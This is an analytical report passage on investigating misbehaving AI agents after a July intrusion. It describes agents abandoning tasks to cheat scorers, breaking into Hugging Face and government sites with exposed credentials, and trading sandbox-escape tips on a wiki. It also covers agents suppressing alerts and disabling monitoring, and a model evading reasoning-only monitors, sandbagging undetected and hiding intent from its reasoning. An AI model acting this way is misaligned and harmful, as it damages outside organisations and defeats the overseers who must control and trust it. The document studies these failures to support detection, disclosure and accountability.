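The simplest form of inverse planning assumes a single goal from start to finish. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, a version that allowed the goal to change matched people's judgements better, and it also fits the July transcripts better. Agents began with a programming problem, then looked for ways to cheat, and then took up work for the board. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and METR found that over 90% of them soon joined the attack. One of them, MARB051, had been trying to insert code into the scorer and switched as soon as it read that another agent had found a way into Hugging Face.

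Someone could defend the fixed-aim assumption by saying that these were new means to the same end, since most of the agents still wanted to pass the test. That defense works for MARB051 but is less convincing for agents that gave up their own chances of passing in order to help others. One of these agents, which had a very large budget left, at first worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance, but other agents persuaded it to end the run. Even this agent had a task-related reason, because it believed the scorer would reject its work anyway.

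An early sign of a run's aim becomes less reliable as the run goes on, because the aim can change. If there is a 1% chance that it changes at each of 40 tool calls, the original aim lasts to the end in only 67% of runs. The company should record when it observed each piece of evidence, and look closely at whatever the agent read just before its behaviour changed. For the July agents, that was often a message from another agent.

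### What written reasoning reveals

Models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it seems the most direct way to learn their intent. OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on this reasoning. The strongest argument for this approach is that models need to write to solve hard problems. METR reported that the leading companies' most capable models in early 2026 could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

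A model can more easily leave a thought out of its written reasoning when the thought is short. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

Those models are now old, but newer evidence is not reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI measures this control by how often a model succeeds when told to write its reasoning in a particular way. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the results for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

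| Model | Attempts in which it controlled its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI also tested whether monitors could catch Astra. One monitor had access only to the model's reasoning, another only to its actions, and a third to both. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage without alerting a monitor, it could often evade the one that checked only reasoning, but it rarely got past close monitoring of its actions. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Having information about a monitor was sometimes enough to make Astra shorten its reasoning when it was doing something wrong.

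There are limits to what Astra can hide. It could solve mathematical problems on the side while working on something else, but a monitor that saw everything and knew what to look for always detected this. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text and concludes that the risk may be largely confined to misconduct that takes little thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can write down the useful parts of a plan, such as a timetable, without ever writing what the plan is for. The objection seems right, and it is a particular problem for inferring intent, which depends on knowing the plan's purpose.

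Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of that drop could come from reasoning that reveals less, though the monitors also saw actions. In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, OpenAI acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the limits of the monitoring.

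OpenAI attributes the decline to greater intelligence, but *Astra is hard to monitor* considers the drop too large for that alone to explain. Astra also uses some looped processing, in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning.

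Suppose the company in the rented-machine example has put the probability that the agent was gathering resources at 38%, and then finds nothing in the agent's reasoning about keeping machines for later. If an agent that was gathering resources would mention it 90% of the time, the probability falls to 6%. If it would mention it only half the time, the probability falls to 23%. Reasoning that openly describes a forbidden aim is still strong evidence, as it was in July. Reasoning that mentions no such aim was always weaker evidence, and with models like Astra it should count for less than it did a year ago.

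### Comparisons with human offenders

Investigators are likely to rely on what they know about people. The criminologist Donald Cressey, who interviewed embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953), concluded that trusted employees steal when they have a financial problem they feel unable to share, see a way to solve it in secret and can justify it to themselves. Auditors later condensed this into the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation.

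The July incident fits the triangle well. The pressure came from an impossible task, the opportunity from a poorly isolated package service, and the justification from the thought that peers were doing it too. Unlike Cressey's embezzlers, however, the agents announced their problem to everyone who could read the board.

Personal gain and fear of punishment also apply poorly to agents as motives. Agents agreed to experiments that one coordinator described as "permadeath", and only three to six in all the transcripts considered alerting a human, though METR describes no reprisal against them for it. They visibly feared a failing score. Minutes before finishing, one agent removed a device it had built to spy on the scorer because it judged the risk to its own result too high. Recruiters for dangerous experiments looked for agents with little of their budget left, reasoning that these had the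 least to lose.

The company can therefore ask the same questions as investigators about circumstances, such as which obstacle the agent faced and what it could access. But the company should not expect a guilty agent to act secretively, protect itself or profit from what it did.

### Judging the action or the aim

Given these difficulties, the company might prefer to ignore intent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should hold AI systems to objective standards of behaviour and make the people and companies that design and use them responsible. The van-price case shows why this approach is appealing. Permission G-117 covers four countries, but the run downloaded files for twelve. The company can establish this without knowing what the agent intended, and the vendor's loss is the same whatever the intent. An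 objective rule also works before any harm occurs, because a gateway can refuse the Portuguese file whatever the agent's reason for requesting it.

A monitoring system that required proof of bad intent would miss honest mistakes, which can do just as much damage. It would also encourage people to accept an agent's explanation of its own actions. Anthropic's reviewer avoids this problem because it never receives the explanation.

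But a breach of permission doesn't indicate what else to look for. Suppose a search for leftover keys, scheduled programs and hidden copies costs $2,000 and would prevent $50,000 of harm if the agent was gathering resources. If the company knows only about the rental, the probability that the agent was doing so is 1%, and the search is worth about $500. If the company also knows that the agent kept the machines, the search is worth about $19,000. The company should release the machines in either case, but only an estimate of the agent's aim can justify the search.

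The right fix also depends on the agent's aim. If agents cheat because their tasks are impossible, the company can give them an approved way to report that a task cannot be done, but that would not stop an agent that seeks machines for some other purpose. For this reason, METR has called for investigations into the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them. According to The Decoder, outside researchers would run the models involved in similar situations, interview staff, search the training data for earlier examples, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause.

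The July investigation could do little of this. Its scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the agents, so METR could not question it or repeat the situation. One OpenAI researcher said that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain much of the agents' loyalty to the board, but nobody outside the company has been able to check.

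The research company should therefore use permissions to decide whether to stop an action, and its estimate of the agent's aim to decide what to search for and what to change. It can easily improve that estimate for the van-price run by adding a line to the top of the script that lists the countries the licence covers, then rerunning the update 50 times on a copy of the vendor's site. If the agent usually stops to ask, it probably hadn't noticed the problem the first time. If it reads the notice and runs the script anyway, the company has evidence that its agents may also ignore the terms of other licences they handle.

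## Reviewing past activity, notifying those affected and protecting privacy

If run-48213 ignored one licence, earlier runs may have ignored others without anyone complaining. To find out, the research company has to search its old records. OpenAI began a similar search after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and keeps finding more cases. In late July it acknowledged that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to an OpenAI update quoted in Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Because OpenAI was searching more records, the increase does not mean its agents were misbehaving more often.

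### Searching 50 petabytes

OpenAI is searching back, month by month, through about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records from training and testing. The search uses roughly 7,000 GPUs and costs over $500,000 a day, or about $3 per GPU-hour. Reuters reports that OpenAI expects the search to take months. At 90 days, it would cost about $45 million, or 90 cents per gigabyte. At that price, the research company could search a month of its own full records, at most about 330 GB, for about $300.

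The search has four stages.

1. Known indicators: OpenAI looks for cases in which models changed websites or used passwords or other credentials, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian.
2. Automated screening: AI reviewers narrow down the results in three passes.
3. Human confirmation: investigators examine each remaining case.
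4. Notification: OpenAI contacts the organisation if the case meets its criteria.

The research company's indicators would be the vendor key, the file-sharing account and any download that a run's permission did not cover.

The screening makes the work manageable but misses some real cases. Suppose the first search returns a million records, 400 of which show misconduct, and each AI pass keeps 95% of the real cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

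| After | Real cases left | Harmless records left |
|---|---|---|
| Search for indicators | 400 | 999,600 |
| First AI pass | 380 | 99,960 |
| Second AI pass | 361 | 9,996 |
| Third AI pass | 343 | 1,000 |

Reviewing the remaining 1,343 records at 15 minutes each would take one person about eight weeks. That person would never see the 57 real cases that the AI reviewers discarded. The table's figures also depend on each pass making its mistakes independently. If all three passes use the same model, the later ones will probably repeat the first one's judgements, so they will discard fewer real cases, but also fewer harmless records, than the table shows.

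No search can find activity that the records omit. OpenAI's audit logs for business customers had such a gap. After the company reorganised some software in November 2025, an incorrect setting made the logs omit some entries. OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries, and it began investigating only in February 2026, after customers complained. A deployer can add such an alert in an afternoon. Deliberate gaps are harder to rule out. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* mentions an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

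### When to notify an organisation

OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model got past the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its systems. OpenAI sorts the cases into five groups. The examples and questions in the table are illustrations.

| Kind of case | Example | What the recipient should check |
|---|---|---|
| Access control bypass | Reading a page meant for logged-in staff | Which pages its server sent |
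| Use of exposed credentials | Logging in with a key that somebody had posted publicly | Who else has used the key |
| Query or command injection | Typing database commands into a search box | Whether the database carried them out |
| Access to runtime internals | Reading the settings of the program that runs a site | Whether the settings contained passwords |
| Agent spam | Posting messages for other agents on a public wiki | Which posts remain, and who has replied |

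OpenAI states that a notice doesn't necessarily mean that a model saw private information or compromised a system. When a model's activity exposes a possible weakness, OpenAI prefers to notify even if it cannot tell whether the information was meant to be public. This seems right, because checking an unnecessary notice takes the recipient a few hours, while failing to send a needed one may leave a weakness that someone else could exploit. However, this policy means that the figure of "more than 100 organisations" counts notices and can't be used as a count of break-ins.

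Under the same criteria, the research company would notify the statistics office if the faulty script had slowed the office's site down. It would not notify the data vendor, even though the vendor is the one that suffered a loss, because the agent used a valid key and the downloads caused no outage. The company should therefore add breaches of licences and contracts to its criteria.

A useful notice gives the recipient details to search for in its own records. The notice to the vendor would include the time of each download, the company's outgoing network addresses, the file names and a contact who can answer questions. It should also state what the company has not been able to check, such as whether anyone opened the public link to the price table before the company removed it.

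### The Australian government sites

The notification that OpenAI has described in most detail concerns a group of Australian government sites. In June, during training and testing, OpenAI's agents accessed sites belonging to four agencies in ways the agencies had not authorised. One was the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. One of the tasks was a harmless request to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says that so many of the affected sites belong to governments and universities partly because research agents look for authoritative sources.

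Shortly afterwards, it emerged that agents had also accessed a New South Wales government site in June and obtained historical bushfire data that was not public.

| Case | Access | OpenAI finds it | OpenAI notifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal and three other agencies' sites | June | Mid-August | 10–24 September |
| New South Wales bushfire data | June | 29 September | After a 48-hour review |

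In the Medicare group, OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to find the activity and then nearly four weeks to send the first notice. In the bushfire case, it took at least 13 weeks to find the activity but only two days to review it. By then Australia's prime minister had publicly called the Medicare access a hack, so OpenAI had a strong reason to hurry. The comparison suggests that most of the four weeks in the Medicare group was avoidable, although dealing with several agencies may take longer than dealing with one.

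After such delays, the recipient may already have deleted its own evidence. An agency that deletes its web server logs after 60 days would have lost the last of its June records by the end of August, before the first notice arrived. OpenAI says the agents accessed no individual patient, medical or crime records. This is plausible for sites that mainly publish statistics, but an agency without logs could not confirm it and would have to rely on OpenAI's account.

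Early statements about the extent of a case can also go out of date. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported on 2 October that the only confirmed unauthorised access in Australia was to the Medicare portal, and that agents had used only public information on the other sites. OpenAI disclosed the bushfire case that evening. While a review is running, the company should date every such statement and say which months it has searched.

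### What outsiders found

Outside researchers found some cases without OpenAI's help. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the public internet for signs of unauthorised agents. According to TNW, they found two months of activity on a German programming wiki, where agents had been exchanging tips on cheating in tests and escaping from sandboxes. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

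The wiki's records contained the messages, account names and times, but not the agents' tasks or proof of who ran them. TNW calls the attribution circumstantial because it relied partly on the names of about half the accounts, which suggested a link to OpenAI but could have been chosen by anyone. OpenAI later described the activity as misalignment, meaning that an AI system did not follow human intentions. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say when it first learned of the activity.

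The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also drew its conclusions as a recipient of agent activity. It believes that OpenAI's agents made unapproved edits to its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to break into a note-taking tool. It also thinks their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. A site can measure an outage well but may not be able to separate the agents' traffic from everyone else's. OpenAI could supply the times and number of its agents' requests, but only Wikimedia can determine how they affected its servers.

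Outside discoveries can also be used to estimate how much an internal review has missed. Suppose the review has found 100 affected organisations and outsiders have independently found 20, of which 15 are on the review's list. The review then seems to catch 15 out of 20, or 75%, so the true total would be about

100 × 20 / 15 ≈ 133.

Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations by marking some fish and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. With only 20 cases, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 110 to nearly 200. It could be higher if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases, such as public posts, and miss less visible ones. OpenAI could publish the two numbers needed for this estimate without naming any organisation.

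### Public disclosure and legal duties

When the wiki case became public, OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. On 16 September it published its own framework. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The first reports under the framework covered six incidents (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Reuters also observes that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. To judge whether the framework helps, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI found each incident and when it told those affected.

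The law imposes a patchwork of duties on logs and incidents.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, or in regulated products | Keep logs for at least six months; providers report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |
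| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most capable models | Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
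| New York's RAISE Act | The largest developers | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokerage firms in the United States, suggests in its 2026 oversight report that firms track what their agents do and decide, monitor which systems and data the agents can reach, and consider where a person should approve an action. The guidance creates no new rules, but firms' existing duties to supervise staff and keep records apply whatever technology they use.

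These laws do not clearly cover the July intrusion. The EU's Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a closed test counts as real-world if agents escape from it. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the intrusion injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this provision applies to the July agents.

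None of the duties in the table apply to the research company, and neither does the guidance, because the company does not train models or sell securities and price research is not a high-risk use. The company must still comply with its contracts and with data protection law.

Reports under these laws go to public authorities. The largest gap is that none of the duties in the table requires a developer to tell a website's owner that the developer's agent got in. OpenAI's 100 notices therefore depended largely on its own policy, and another company could choose to send none.

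### How agent logs become profiles of people

A review like OpenAI's requires stored records, and records of agents are often records of people. OpenAI's privacy policy lists records of a user's network address, the time of each visit, the features they use, the actions they take and the people they interact with. An agent's records add the documents it reads, the purchases it makes and the user's reasons for those purchases.

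Linked records reveal more than any single record. Suppose a person's agent books a clinic appointment on Monday, compares the prices of a medicine on Wednesday and looks for an employment lawyer on Friday. Anyone who links the three runs could guess that the person is ill and in trouble at work. The research company's logs could similarly reveal that a client plans to enter the used-van market in four countries. The methods that connect a stolen key to its user can also link these runs, so a team that investigates misconduct could use them to study its own customers.

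The logs contain information about outsiders too. An employee of the dealers' association who replied to an agent never agreed to the research company's privacy terms and may not know that the company has kept the message.

There are four main ways to reduce this exposure, and each makes some investigations harder.

| Approach | How it protects people | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | The deployer deletes records after a fixed time | Anything discovered later |
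| Redaction | Software removes names and secrets, or replaces them with codes | The meaning of messages; matches with records outside the company |
| Restricted queries | Investigators get answers to approved questions, without the underlying text | Patterns that nobody thought to ask about |
| Independent custody | An outside body holds the records, or a key to them | Speed, and the custodian may lack the context to interpret a request |

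#### Short retention

Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30-day retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Thirty days would have been enough for the data vendor's complaint, which arrived after three weeks. It would have been too short for the Australian cases, since OpenAI found the June activity in mid-August at the earliest. A company can delay deletion only for problems it already knows about.

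#### Redaction

It is best to replace a sensitive value, such as a vendor key, with the same random-looking code wherever it appears, so that investigators can find every run that used it without seeing the value itself. An ordinary hash is not safe if the original value is easy to guess. For example, a computer that tries a billion values a second could go through all ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds. The company should compute the codes with a secret key and keep that key away from the investigators.

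Removing names from a log does not make the people in it anonymous. Suppose the log still shows a user's city (shared by one customer in 200), industry (one in 20), bank (one in 10) and usual working hours (one in 5). If these traits are independent, only one customer in 200,000 has all four, so a service with 500,000 customers would have two or three who match.

#### Restricted queries

OpenAI began testing such a system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers in August 2026. Software reviews a customer's activity for signs of misuse while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content. TNW's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a second version, in which OpenAI stores the content but only the customer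 holds the encryption keys.

The argument for the system is that banks and hospitals often cannot let a supplier keep their data. OpenAI also wants to detect misuse that is visible only across several interactions, without letting its staff read those interactions.

OpenAI's privacy-focused approach to data retention is much less suited to searching past activity. If OpenAI learned of a new kind of misconduct, it could not look for earlier examples unless each customer still had the records and agreed to help. A customer who had caused the problem would control the evidence. The privacy protection is also limited to eligible business customers. Abdullahi notes in *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* that people on ordinary ChatGPT plans do not get it.

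#### Independent custody

An outside custodian makes it harder for a company to browse its customers' records or destroy embarrassing ones. The research company could encrypt its logs and split the key between itself, an auditor and a lawyer for its clients, so that any two of them could open the logs. The company then couldn't open them alone, and no single custodian could block an investigation. But the custodians would need to be available even at night, because investigators may need the logs urgently. A tamper-evident log can't replace this arrangement, because it doesn't control who reads the records.

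#### A policy for the research company

These approaches work better together. The company could keep a short record of each action (time, run, credential, target and result) for a year, with codes in place of names. It could keep the full contents for 90 days and stop deletion for any run connected with a complaint. The short records would take up about 40 GB and the full contents up to a terabyte, and storing both would cost around $30 a month. At that price the company could easily keep everything for ever, so it needs a written limit. EU data protection law also forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

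The company should also log its investigators' searches and the reason for each one. Someone outside the team should review a sample, because the tools that investigators use to trace a stolen key also let them look up a former partner's purchases.

### Who checks OpenAI's account

Most of what the public knows about the review comes from OpenAI. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the agreements' terms.

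| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a further study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
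| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for early 2027; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

OpenAI says the assessors will have deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools. According to ITPro, the company believes this will help them find failures it had not anticipated. It also believes the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. OpenAI notes that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

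Critics object mainly to the gap between the terms and Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx says that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

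Apollo's terms offer some protection against a misleading report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

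Employees may also be reluctant to speak freely. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and one of whom was METR's technical contact for it. According to thezvi, the stated reason concerned inappropriate sharing of information with outside collaborators. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they followed the working norms of the time and that colleagues no longer know what they may discuss. They have an obvious interest in that account, but an employee who had watched the dismissals might well hesitate to volunteer information to an assessor.

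The scopes also leave out much of what this section has covered. None of the four is due to check whether the 50-petabyte search missed cases, or whether OpenAI notified everyone it should have. Apollo comes closest, because one of the claims it will test is that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use. METR had proposed analysing internal incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion, but the agreed scope is narrower. An assessor could test the search with fairly little effort by having people read a random sample of the records that the AI reviewers discarded, weighted towards those that came close to passing.

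### California's lawsuit

Public authorities can demand records that a voluntary assessor cannot. In August, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for all its materials on how it discovered the July intrusion, its internal investigation and other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November.

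The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), relaying an NBC News report, adds that only 27 of these cases were public. These numbers are not comparable with the 100 notices, because one incident can affect several organisations, or none outside OpenAI.

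Much of the dispute is about records. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. He also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Both sides could be partly right, since OpenAI could have published a great deal about some incidents and withheld details of others.

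They also disagree about whether OpenAI should have seen the July attack coming. OpenAI called it unprecedented. The complaint calls it entirely foreseeable, alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The warnings of May and June suggested that another escape was likely, but not what its target would be. The court has not yet tested any of these allegations.

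Bonta wants the court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers unlawful. If the case continues, his lawyers may obtain internal records that neither METR nor the new assessors have been able to see. These could show when staff first knew of each incident and who decided whether to report it. They would also contain information about users and the organisations that agents entered, so the court would have to decide how much to keep confidential.
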